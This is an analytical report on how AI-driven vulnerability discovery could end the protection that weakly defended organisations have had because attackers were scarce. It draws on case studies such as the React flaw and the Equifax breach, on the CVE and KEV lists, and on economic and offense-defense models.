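# Automated vulnerability discovery and the security of relying on scarce attackers

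## How software flaws are found, used and fixed

Two organisations run the same server software, and both have missed an update that fixes a serious flaw. Anyone who knew how to use the flaw could break into either. During the following year an attacker breaks into one, copies its customer records and demands money to keep them private. Nobody tries the other. The servers are identical, so the difference must come from the attackers. Perhaps there were too few of them to attack every vulnerable organisation, or perhaps the first organisation looked richer. If many organisations are safe only through this kind of luck, what happens to them when flaws become easy to find and use?

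A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend to allow. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability, or the code that does so. In automated vulnerability discovery, a program, increasingly an AI system, searches for vulnerabilities in place of a person. Both the people who repair software and the people who attack it can use this method. Which group gains more depends a good deal on what happens between when someone finds a flaw and when the last affected machine is fixed.

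### The life of one flaw

A flaw in React went from private report to widespread attack within days. React is a free code library for building websites, and one part of it runs on the website's server. A mistake in that part let a stranger without an account run code on the server. According to React's notice (2025), four releases contained the mistake. Next.js and several other popular toolkits included or relied on the faulty packages, so a company could have the flaw without choosing the code that contained it.

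On 29 November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw privately through Meta's bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day. On 1 December the React team had a fix and began working with hosting companies and other software projects to test it and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December the team released the fix and published the flaw as CVE-2025-55182, its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

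Davidson could instead have kept the flaw secret, used it or sold it, as some finders do, including governments. The US National Security Agency knew about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and warned Microsoft only after outsiders had leaked the agency's exploit.

The React fix had to be public to be of any use, but publishing a fix also helps attackers. A patch changes some lines of a program, and anyone can compare the old and new versions to see where the mistake was. The catalogue entry gives further clues. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) require each entry to name at least one product that has or may have the flaw, give the type of flaw and describe it in prose. Defenders need this information to find out whether they are affected, but it narrows an attacker's search from a whole program to a small part of one.

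The React team held back the technical details until the fix had spread, but this seems to have delayed attackers very little. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), a case study from Japan's coordination centre for computer incidents, describes how attackers quickly built the flaw into their tools after its disclosure, with many using it within a few days.

After a fix is released, each server owner still has to learn that it exists, work out which machines need it, and install it without breaking whatever runs on them. The National Academies' consultation *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists this among the defensive tasks that are harder to speed up than an attacker's work, because it requires coordination between teams and a careless update can cause new problems. It also describes an older imbalance in which defenders have to protect every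 way into a system but an attacker needs only one.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how attackers breached Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, through one web application it had failed to patch. On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for web applications, announced a serious flaw. The US government alerted Equifax, which circulated the warning widely. Its staff finished patching a few days later but missed one old application. Equifax relied on employees to know which software ran where, and an internal audit had criticised its handling of patches years before. The attack began on 13 May and went unnoticed for 76 days. By then the intruders, whom Murphy and Stone identify as Chinese state actors, had taken records on about 148 million Americans.

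They remark that if the attackers had been less motivated, the forgotten system might have gone unnoticed until routine maintenance replaced it. Equifax would then have had the same weakness but no breach, like the luckier of the two organisations above.

When an owner patches late, an attacker may already be inside the system, and the patch will not remove them. For this reason, a June directive from CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, tells federal agencies to check in certain cases whether someone broke in before they applied the patch.

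### Zero-days and n-days

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. An n-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known and usually has a patch, but is still exploitable on systems that nobody has updated. The patch gap, which n-day attackers rely on, is the period when a fix exists but many systems lack it.

One flaw can be a zero-day and later an n-day. WannaCry, a program that spread across the world in 2017, locking the files on each computer and demanding a ransom, was based on a Windows flaw that the National Security Agency had kept to itself. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry appeared, so the flaw was an n-day for WannaCry's victims, and anyone who had installed the patch was safe from that attack. Murphy and Stone rightly object to classifying WannaCry as a zero-day attack, which is an easy mistake to make because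 the exploit had once been secret.

Fast patching does not help against a zero-day, because there is no patch to install. The system's owner can only limit what strangers can reach and watch for signs of a break-in. A patch does protect against an n-day if the owner installs it before an attack. To use a zero-day, someone must find an unknown flaw and work out how to exploit it, whereas an n-day attacker starts out knowing roughly where the flaw is and often has exploit code that someone else wrote.

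*Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), reports that only the best-resourced groups used to hold zero-day exploits, and that they guarded them closely. The analysts now see Chinese-linked espionage groups apparently sharing exploits with each other, and less time passing between an n-day's disclosure and its widespread use by several groups. N-days are probably the bigger worry for a poorly defended company. Murphy and Stone argue that attacks on such companies often succeed because of late patches and other human failures, without any new technical discovery.

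### What the CVE and KEV lists record

Nearly every measurement of this process relies on two kinds of list, and both have gaps that matter when someone starts counting.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is one numbered entry in the public catalogue. Organisations that can assign the numbers include software makers, open-source projects, researchers and national response teams. The maker of the affected product usually gets the first opportunity to assign one. The CVE Program asks for entries whether or not a fix exists, even for products that their makers no longer repair.

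The catalogue covers only flaws that somebody has disclosed or expects to disclose. It has no entries for flaws that nobody has found, or that an intelligence agency or a criminal keeps secret. The rules also discourage entries for products that were never publicly available, so software that organisations write for their own use, such as an old billing system, may have many flaws that are not listed. The catalogue generally excludes settings that an administrator has knowingly made less secure and passwords that employees have given away.

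Counting entries is also a poor way to measure exposure because the rules require one entry for all products that share the same faulty code. An entry may therefore describe a flaw in an obscure program or one in half the websites a person visits in a day.

Entries have also become less informative. The US standards institute NIST runs a companion database and used to try to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE. In April 2026 it began adding these details only to entries that meet its criteria for importance, because submissions were arriving faster than its staff could analyse them (NIST, 2026). The other entries remain listed, but a small organisation that uses NIST's scores to decide what to patch first may find that they have none.

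Most vulnerabilities in the catalogue are never used in a known attack. A vulnerability is called a known exploited vulnerability, or KEV, if there is evidence of real attacks using it. CISA keeps the best-known list of KEVs, which it set up in 2021 along with a directive that set deadlines for federal agencies to patch the listed flaws but no penalty for missing them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

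CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a place on the list. The flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and owners must have a clear way to deal with it, such as installing an update. A failed attempt counts as exploitation, even against a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attackers. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines doesn't count, nor does a researcher's demonstration that an attack would work. An entry therefore means that at least one attacker has tried to use the flaw, but it doesn't show how many organisations were targeted or whether any were harmed.

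Because of the condition about remedies, a flaw that attackers are using does not qualify until a remedy exists, even though an exploited flaw with no remedy is arguably the worst kind.

The security firm VulnCheck keeps a separate, much longer list. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) compares the two lists and finds that VulnCheck's covers several times as many software makers and products, often with earlier evidence of exploitation. CISA's entries lean towards widely used products that matter to the federal government. VulnCheck has an interest in the comparison, but its list plausibly has broader coverage and earlier evidence, because the firm gathers reports from many outside sources and runs vulnerable machines to see who attacks them. The firm measures the timing of exploitation relative to the CVE's publication, and warns that a flaw attacked on publication day is not necessarily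 a zero-day, because a patch may already have been available.

Neither list can include attacks that nobody noticed. Charrier and colleagues give the same caution about their zero-day figures, which are based on detected and disclosed cases. They suspect the figures undercount cases involving equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls, because most of it cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder. Break-ins at poorly staffed organisations with little monitoring are also among the least likely to appear on any list.

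Under CISA's newer directive, a flaw's presence on the KEV list no longer determines by itself how urgently agencies must patch it. Agencies must also weigh whether the machine is exposed to the internet, how much control the flaw gives an attacker, and whether an attacker can automate the exploit. Automation matters because an attack that needs no human attention for each victim is scalable, meaning that its total cost hardly rises with the number of targets.

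### Who attacks, and the work it takes

Criminals mostly want money, which they get by selling or misusing stolen data, or by extortion. Charrier and colleagues describe a campaign in which intruders spent months inside companies' installations of an Oracle business system, at first using flaws that had no patch. Executives at many organisations then received emails alleging that their data had been stolen.

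States attack software to get information or the ability to disrupt. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) lists both among the aims of state-backed attackers against American infrastructure. Commercial surveillance vendors sell governments and other customers the means to break into phones and browsers, so their customers can use zero-days without the skill to find them.

An intrusion has several stages, and until recently most of them needed a capable person. Someone had to choose a target by judging who had something worth taking and whether there was a way in, and someone had to gain access by writing or obtaining an exploit or by deceiving an employee. Writing an exploit was specialist work that took around three weeks on average, according to an estimate that Murphy and Stone cite.

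The first machine an intruder reaches rarely holds what they came for, and no two organisations arrange their networks alike, so after breaking in, a person had to look around, adapt and move from system to system. Someone then had to sort through stolen files for anything valuable, or press the victim to pay. The criminal group Conti, whose internal operations researchers have studied, advertised jobs that required substantial knowledge and training.

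Worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, are the exception. The WannaCry worm reached an enormous number of computers without anyone choosing them as targets. It was far less effective at the last stage, as the ransoms it collected were tiny compared with the damage it did.

Murphy and Stone conclude that the supply of trained people limited the number of attacks, because vulnerable companies always far outnumbered the people able to attack them. Well-paid, lawful software jobs compete for the same people. The next section covers whether a given organisation was worth an attacker's time, which depends on costs and expected returns.

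### Herd-based security

Herd-based security is the protection an organisation gets because attackers are few and other targets are easier or more rewarding. Similarly, any one animal in a grazing herd is fairly safe as long as there are only a few lions, because the lions can eat only so much and tend to catch the slow animals.

Herd immunity is something else, despite the name. When most of a town is immune to measles, the virus runs out of people to pass through, and even a baby too young for the vaccine is safer. The protected members shield the others. A company that patches its servers does nothing of the sort for an unpatched competitor, which is exactly as easy to break into as before, and an attacker who fails at the first company may well try the second. (Worms are again a partial exception. WannaCry travelled between machines, so each patched machine closed off a route.)

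A well-defended organisation can expect its precautions to keep working as the number of attackers grows, at least up to a point. An organisation that relies on herd-based security depends on how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and which targets they prefer, so its security can get much worse even if its own systems stay the same.

Being secure and simply not being attacked can look the same from inside an organisation, because in both cases years pass without a damaging attack. Murphy and Stone use the name trailing-edge organisations for those with old software, few security staff and slow patching, and describe their position as a form of "security by obscurity". The phrase usually refers to hiding how a system works, but here it means being too unremarkable for attackers to bother with. When such an organisation gets through a year without a damaging attack, its managers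 see no reason to spend more on security the next year, even though they have learned almost nothing about what would happen if someone did attack.

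## Why most organisations have escaped attack, and what cheap attacks change

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why everyone isn't hacked every day. Estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5%, even though many people were careless about security. In one survey 90% of users shared passwords across accounts, and another study found that fewer than 40% of system administrators had installed a long-available patch against a worm called Slapper. These figures conflict with the common claim among security specialists that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. If attackers always looked for the one defence each owner had neglected, most people on the internet would be in constant trouble.

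Most organisations have escaped attack partly because there have been far fewer attackers than targets. The weakest-link idea assumes one defender and one attacker who won't give up. Herley, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, uses a figure of two billion internet users. Even two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers worldwide, would have had a thousand users each to deal with. A bank or a ministry may well face an attacker who tries everything, but there were never enough such attackers to target everyone this way.

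This work mostly concerns consumers, and criminals who want money. It leaves out spies and anyone with a grudge. A company has more to steal than a household and often runs servers that strangers can probe, so the reasoning applies to organisations better than the numbers do.

### Attacking everyone or attacking someone

The rest of the answer is the cost of attacking. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares scalable attacks, such as spam, with targeted attacks, which take effort for each target, so that attacking twice as many costs twice as much. For both kinds, the attacker's income is the number of people attacked, times the share who succumb, times the average amount gained from each victim.

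In one documented spam campaign, the spammers sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If they only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour on each target, at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people. To do as well as the spammers, she would have to earn about 900,000 times as much per target. More persuasive emails wouldn't make up that difference. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic fraudulent email and 72% for a personalised one, which is only 4.5 times as many.

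A targeted attacker needs victims who are worth far more than average, and she needs to be able to identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough to make this possible (by the figure Herley uses, fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average), but that also means she should ignore almost everyone. By contrast, Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) reports that Herley, in a conference talk, summed up the mass attacker's strategy as "you attack everyone as often as possible". Ordinary people therefore see many attacks, nearly all of them crude.

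Herley calculates that, even with the 4.5-fold improvement, personalising the spam emails would have been profitable only if the extra work cost less than about two thousandths of a cent per email. No human could work that cheaply. A language model might, although the limit is low even for a machine, and this possibility is one reason to revisit these economic models now.

### How careful users protect careless ones

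Even an attack that reaches everyone cheaply may not pay. Florêncio and Herley write the mass attacker's expected profit as

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … ) − C(N)

where s is the chance that somebody else, such as the victim's bank, stops the fraud, p is each user's chance of succumbing, G is what the attacker would gain from that user, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N of them. The more effort a user makes, the lower that user's p. The attacker's income thus depends on the efforts of the whole population added together, which the authors call a sum-of-effort defence, and one person's weakest link matters very little.

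"Where Do All the Attacks Go?" uses the example of a dog's name as a bank password to show how an attack that looks easy can earn very little. Suppose 1% of customers use such a password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account per million customers tried. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the proceeds, so each attacker's average return per customer tried is a hundred-millionth of the value of one account.

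The dog owners escape because other people chose better passwords. This is closer to herd immunity than herd-based security usually is, because the careful protect the careless. But it works only if finding out who is careless takes the attacker some effort. A company with an outdated server on the open internet probably gets little benefit from its neighbours' diligence, because an attacker can find the server with almost no effort. Murphy and Stone note that modern tools can scan all of IPv4, the internet's older address system, in a few minutes, and that many applications reveal which version they are running.

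### The trouble with rare victims

An attacker who cannot afford to attack everyone has to choose, and will often choose wrongly. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), treats this like a problem in medical screening. Some fraction d of the population are viable targets, each of whom brings a net gain G. Attacking anyone else wastes the cost of the attempt, C. Attacking everybody pays only if

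d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred is viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

Below that density, the attacker has to choose targets by outward signs, such as someone's job or address, and these signs become much less reliable as viable targets become rarer. If 1% of people are viable, a set of signs might be right about nine in ten of the people it picks out. If only one person in 100,000 is viable, the same signs will be right less than 1% of the time. (Herley gives 0.09%, but that figure relies on an approximation that breaks down here, and the full form of Bayes's theorem gives about 0.9%.) The attacker has to attack only the few people who look almost certain to be viable and leave the other viable ones alone. A tenfold fall in density can therefore reduce the number of victims found a thousandfold.

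It also explains why the scammers in the title tell a ridiculous story about West African riches. Their first email costs nothing to send, but every reply leads to a long correspondence. The story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so only the most gullible write back.

A scan gives an attacker some idea of which companies they could break into. To work out whether a break-in would make money, the attacker has to judge what the company has, how badly the company needs it and whether it has backups.

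This does not make carelessness safe in general. Herley says that if an attack cost nothing, the profit condition would no longer rule out any attack, and the old advice to neglect no defence would again apply to everyone. He thought attacks would never be quite free. If they were, he argues, criminals would attack every target continuously and spam would drown out all other traffic. In his account, attacks are limited mainly by the attacker's costs, most of which were labour.

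### Protection by profit and protection by rank

Two limits on attackers may be protecting an organisation, and cheap attacks affect them differently. Under a profit limit, an attacker goes after a target only if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of the attack. Under a capacity limit, attackers have time for only K of the M vulnerable targets, so they take the best K, and a target's safety depends on its rank. The capacity limit follows from Herley's observation that an attacker who can reach only part of a population does best by choosing its most valuable members.

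Florêncio and Herley similarly distinguish their own model from a "weakest-target" game that other researchers had studied, in which whoever has spent least on defence succumbs. In Florêncio and Herley's model, even people who have spent nothing escape as long as there are too few of them to make the attack profitable.

An example with invented figures shows how the limits combine. Five organisations are vulnerable, and an attack on any one of them has a 5% chance of success.

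| Organisation (all figures invented) | Gain if the attack works | Expected gain | Worth attacking at $2,000 per target? | Worth attacking at $50 per target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturer | $200,000 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Law firm | $60,000 | $3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Dental practice | $15,000 | $750 | No | Yes |
| Village sports club | $600 | $30 | No | No |

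If an attack costs $2,000 per target and succeeds 5% of the time, it is profitable only when a success would bring in more than $40,000. If the cost falls to $50, the threshold falls to $1,000. A dental practice that was not worth attacking at the higher cost can then become a profitable target, even if nothing about the practice has changed.

Now suppose the attackers have time for only two targets. They choose the insurer and the manufacturer, and skip the law firm because it ranks third, though it would be profitable too. If the cost per attack falls to $50 but they still have time for only two, they choose the same two. If they have time for all five but each attack still costs $2,000, they add only the law firm. The dental practice is in danger only if attacks become cheaper and the attackers also have time for more of them.

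If all five organisations improve their defences equally, fewer attacks will succeed, but the ranking stays the same and the attackers still go after the top two. An organisation protected by its rank can also lose that protection without changing anything itself, because a more attractive target has closed down or K has gone up.

Once K reaches M, rank no longer matters, because attackers have time for every target. The law firm gains nothing from being less attractive than the insurer. An organisation's safety then depends on its absolute security, which is how likely an attack is to succeed, given what the organisation is worth and what the attempt costs. An attack breaks even when its chance of success equals its cost divided by the gain. For the dental practice, that was about 13% at the old price, so a 5% chance of success was low enough to make an attack unprofitable. At the new price,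 the break-even chance is one in 300, and the practice would have to become 15 times harder to break into. This may be more achievable than it sounds, since Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates that a few more layers of defence can offset exponentially more independent attacks.

In practice, the shortage of skilled attackers and the cost of each attack are linked. An experienced criminal who spends a week on one target gives up what he could have earned from a better one, so the shortage also makes each attack expensive. A machine that replaces skilled labour would ease both limits.

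Attackers also pay some costs only once, however many targets they have. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals have concentrated on popular software even though its makers defend it best. This has given users of obscure programs some protection. If AI makes simple flaws cheap to find, that protection will disappear too, and an organisation with an old niche product may lose all three protections at once.

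### What Murphy and Stone argue

Murphy and Stone predict that far fewer weak, trailing-edge organisations will escape notice. They argue that these organisations spent little on security because they did not expect anyone to attack them. In their view, AI removes the limit that skilled labour placed on the number of attacks, lets many more people become attackers, and makes attackers harder to identify and punish.

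To support their first premise, Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password), and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Companies also tend to raise their security spending sharply after a successful attack. Murphy and Stone infer that managers had thought an attack was unlikely or wouldn't do much damage.

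Managers may plausibly have spent little on security because they expected attackers to go elsewhere, but the figures would look the same if managers were slow to act or could not find staff. Equifax knew from its own audit what was wrong and still failed to act. Companies also have a reason to underspend even when they expect an attack, because much of the harm from a stolen customer database falls on the customers. The argument doesn't depend much on what managers believed. It requires only that organisations could survive low spending because attackers usually went elsewhere. Far more organisations had weak security than suffered serious breaches, which supports that fairly well.

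The argument depends mainly on the premise about labour. Murphy and Stone expect attackers to automate the control of an attack while it is running, including the search through a victim's files for the most valuable ones. They think this matters most when many targets become available at once, for instance when someone finds a flaw in a widely used product.

Carlini and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. Attackers have had to choose between putting great effort into one valuable target and using the same crude attack on millions. An AI system that can adapt to each victim lets them tailor attacks at that scale. It does not have to be very reliable. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the takings. In May 2025, when the paper appeared, Carlini and colleagues still rated models below expert humans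 at finding and exploiting flaws. They based their argument on the models' ability to interpret unfamiliar data and adapt to it without human help. Some of the attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected models to get cheaper.

How much cheap attacks change depends on whether limited capacity was really what held attackers back, and there is some testimony against that. *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, an essay from the Golden Gate Institute, quotes a panellist as saying that ransomware groups all use a cheap new exploit as soon as it appears, and that the spike in attacks ends a couple of weeks later because they have "used up" the vulnerable victims. If that is typical, attackers with a ready-made exploit were already running out of targets before they ran out of time. More labour would then add little to that kind of attack and would mainly affect everything that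 used to need a specialist: finding new flaws, working through an unfamiliar network, and dealing with victims who were not worth a person's attention. But this is one practitioner's impression, and it doesn't show how many vulnerable organisations the groups considered and skipped.

Murphy and Stone argue that an attacker used to need at least a basic knowledge of computer science, which took a long time to acquire. An AI system can coach a beginner through the steps and may eventually do all of them. More people will probably attempt attacks, but total takings may not grow in proportion, because newcomers who use the same tools will find the same victims. Florêncio and Herley show that when several attackers succeed against one victim, each can expect only a share. This does little to protect trailing-edge organisations, because competition over the most attractive targets gives newcomers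 a good reason to try less attractive ones.

The claim about attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, seems to be the weakest of the three. Investigators look for reused code, working hours that suggest a time zone, file-naming habits, and a motive that points to a particular state. An AI system can write new code for each attack and work around the clock, and it may have no information about who is operating it. Murphy and Stone accept that defenders will also get better data and eventually better methods, so they make the claim only for the short term. An attacker who uses a company's hosted model also leaves a record of requests with that company. Identifying a criminal never guaranteed an arrest, particularly where the criminal's government approved of the attack.

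### Whether access turns into money

Even if all three changes happen and break-ins become cheap, a criminal still has to get paid, which Herley argues is much harder than it looks. A bank can usually reverse a fraudulent transfer, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", a person who receives the money and sends it on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule is good for one or two transfers. Mules are scarce relative to passwords, which would explain reports that stolen bank credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Control of other people's computers was also worth little. One network of hijacked machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

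If attackers are limited by their ability to make money from break-ins, automating the break-ins just gives them more access they don't use. The Golden Gate Institute argues that in attacks generally, speeding up one step moves the bottleneck to the next, and speeding up a step that was already easy achieves almost nothing.

But those examples involve consumers, and extortion works differently. A ransomware group doesn't need a mule to empty anyone's bank account, because the victim sends the money. Carlini and colleagues describe the cost of collecting as relatively low, thanks to a well-developed trade in tools for running the ransom side of an attack. They also expect AI to help with this step. Criminals now lock everyone's files because nearly everyone wants their files back, and studying each victim to find something they would pay more for takes too long. A model could do that reading.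 Criminals would still have other work to do, above all laundering the proceeds, and it isn't obvious that AI makes this easier. The bottleneck objection is a strong reason to doubt that ten times as many break-ins would bring ten times as much profit, but a weaker reason to doubt that small organisations will become worth attacking, since that requires only that the remaining steps cost less than a modest ransom.

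Ransoms might fall as victims multiplied, as the price of stolen goods does, but the comparison is imperfect. Herley shows that mass production makes stolen goods a commodity, so their price drops towards the cost of the cheapest producer. A dental practice that has lost its appointment records, by contrast, wants them back just as badly if a thousand others have lost theirs. But a threat to publish stolen data may lose some force once leaks are common, and buyers want only so many stolen records.

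Suppose, using the invented figures, that the cost per target drops from $2,000 to $50 and every gain shrinks to a tenth of its former size. The dental practice is then worth $1,500 to an attacker, and the expected gain of $75 still exceeds the $50 cost. Gains would have to fall fortyfold, as costs did, to restore the old protection. Falling ransoms would also leave the damage from each attack unchanged, and a victim can lose far more than the criminal gains.

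### Restraint, policing and defence

Attackers may also hold back deliberately. A criminal group that causes too much damage can force a government to respond, and even a government that tolerates such groups may then put pressure on them. The Golden Gate Institute mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. States also have reasons for caution, including fear of retaliation against their own vulnerable systems. If restraint explains why so many weak organisations have been left alone, cheaper attacks might not change much.

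Murphy and Stone reply that holding back requires coordination, which gets harder as more people become able to attack, because any one of them can spoil the arrangement. They add that attackers can't tell in advance how much damage they will do. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led to panic buying of petrol across the South. The alleged attackers later said they had not intended to cause shortages.

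The coordination reply counters the idea that criminals collectively keep the number of attacks down. It does not apply to a criminal who avoids hospitals because he himself fears prison, since he needs no agreement with anyone. In his case, the argument has to rely on attacks being harder to attribute. The Colonial Pipeline attackers misjudged the consequences of their attack, but their hurry to disown those consequences suggests that they did care how governments would react.

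The Golden Gate Institute generalises objections like these, arguing that cybersecurity is an equilibrium in which several forces push back when attacks increase. The best targets run out. Each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the method and block it, and an attacker who relies on a zero-day may lose it once someone detects it. Police and governments take more interest. Victims tighten their defences and software makers give security a higher priority, an effect the essay calls "thermostatic". Sending twice as many fraudulent emails to one company might therefore achieve very little if the first employee's report leads the company to block the rest.

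As the Golden Gate Institute itself points out, an attacker can avoid part of this by spreading the extra attempts over more organisations, provided those organisations don't tell each other what they have seen. Cheap attacks make it easy to spread attempts this way, and small, badly staffed organisations are the least likely to belong to any arrangement for sharing warnings.

The essay also argues that AI would still upset the balance if it relieved all the steps that currently hold an attack back, improved the quality of attacks and not just their number, or gave serious capabilities to people who don't fear retaliation. Fast change would also favour attackers, because a defender has to test a new tool before trusting it with a working business, while an attacker can try things out and discard whatever fails. Murphy and Stone predict most of these conditions, so they disagree with the essay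 less than it first appears. They differ largely on how much the counter-forces absorb, which neither work estimates.

Defences that tighten in response to attacks can reduce an increase in attacks but not prevent it, because they respond only once attacks have increased. They also respond late. Equifax had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security before its breach, and several key objectives were still unmet. Murphy and Stone warn that if attacks rose across the whole economy at once, companies that had put off hiring would all be looking for the same scarce security staff.

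The response would also not be strongest where breaches do the most harm, because a company weighs its own losses. Some companies may reasonably decide that an occasional breach costs less than prevention, while customers bear the identity theft and the public bears the fuel shortage. Larger firms that can afford to react will probably react first. As they become harder to attack, attackers with time to spare have more reason to try the firms that have not yet reacted.

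## Models of the contest between many attackers and layered defences

Software makers and attackers can both use cheap methods of finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the effect of both sides searching more, say ten times as much, depends on how much they were already searching. In their model, increases in effort on both sides at first leave attackers with more usable flaws, but later increases leave them with fewer.

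### When both sides look for flaws

The model counts zero-days. A system contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The attacker spends A units and the defender D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, which happens with probability (N − D)/N. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the attacker can expect to hold

S = A × (N − D) / N

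zero-days.

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides work equally hard. If each finds two, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. This figure peaks at 2.5 when each has found five, then falls to 1.6 at eight each and zero at ten. An attacker who works three times as hard as the defender can expect many more zero-days, with a peak of 6.7, but still has none once the defender has found all ten flaws.

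Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. The invader can concentrate on a gap in the line when both armies are small, but not when both are large enough for the defender to hold the whole front. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect this pattern in every kind of conflict. They think more missiles on both sides would keep favouring the attacker of a ship, because the ship probably can't launch enough interceptors to cover the whole sky. Their result for software therefore depends on defenders being able to find nearly all the flaws.

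It also depends on the software staying the same. Murphy and Stone point out that new features, suppliers' updates and even security fixes can introduce new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe are optimistic about the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers add them. Otherwise, extra effort may keep helping attackers indefinitely.

The model's "defender" is everyone with an interest in fixing the flaws, taken together. A small company can therefore benefit from a software maker's searching without spending anything itself. But many companies run programs they wrote themselves, which no outsider is likely to check. If D is zero, S equals A, and every flaw an attacker finds is a zero-day. Murphy and Stone argue that the model's result assumes defenders who take the risk seriously and can respond in time, and that neither is true of trailing-edge organisations.

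Patching matters even more for these organisations. In the model, a flaw stops mattering once the defender has found it, but in practice it remains an n-day for any organisation that has not installed the fix. Suppose an organisation is missing a share m of the fixes, and attackers can use any flaw with a published fix. They then have S + mD flaws to use against it. If both sides have found all ten flaws and the organisation is missing 30% of the fixes, attackers can use three, whereas the original model gives zero. For an organisation that installs no fixes, the number only rises as both sides search harder.

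### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Even with software that never changes and perfect patching, defenders gain an advantage only if their searching substantially reduces the stock of flaws. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that it did. He took flaws from a public database, dated each by the earliest release known to contain it, and checked whether discoveries slowed as programs aged. For the four programs he examined individually, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. When he pooled all the data, which he says exaggerates any decline, he still estimated that the flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years.

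If the stock is practically inexhaustible, removing one flaw hardly reduces an attacker's chance of finding another. Publishing the flaw, meanwhile, exposes everyone who is slow to patch. Rescorla reasons that publication reduces the expected harm only if

r × (C₁ + C₂) > C₂

where r is the chance that a malicious finder would otherwise discover the same flaw, C₁ is the harm from secret attacks and C₂ is the harm from the attacks that follow publication. When r is close to zero, publishing does more harm than good. Faster patching would reduce C₂ and make publication look better.

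Rescorla's failure to detect a decline does not show that there was none, and he admits that his records were in poor shape. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, got better dates by tracing each flaw through the change history of OpenBSD, a free operating system. People reported 140 flaws over seven and a half years, and 87 of them had been there from the beginning. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. By fitting a statistical model to the reports, Ozment and Schechter estimated that searchers had found about 68% of the old flaws by the end.

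The decline was slow, and half of the reported old flaws took more than two and a half years to find. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline, but he later added a note that the larger data set should replace it. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

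The assumption of unchanging software partly holds for OpenBSD, where at least 61% of the final version's code had not changed since the study began. But Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers were unusually concerned with security, so it is close to a best case. Nobody recorded how much effort people put into searching, and reports may have fallen partly because searchers lost interest. The 68% estimate also covers only the kinds of flaws that people were finding at the time. A better search tool could reveal flaws that earlier methods missed, which would in effect increase N.

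How often two parties find the same flaw is another sign of how far searching depletes the stock. If they rarely do, there are probably many more to find. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, used data on more than 200 exploits from a private group that develops them. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock. Over 90 days, the median was 0.87%. By the end of the 14 years studied, about 40% of the flaws had become public, including a few that the group disclosed itself. On average, an exploit was expected to last 6.9 years before its flaw became public.

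These figures leave out flaws that a second party found and kept secret, so the true overlap was probably higher. Ablon and Bogart suggest that overlap may also have been low because the private group and the public searchers looked for different things with different methods.

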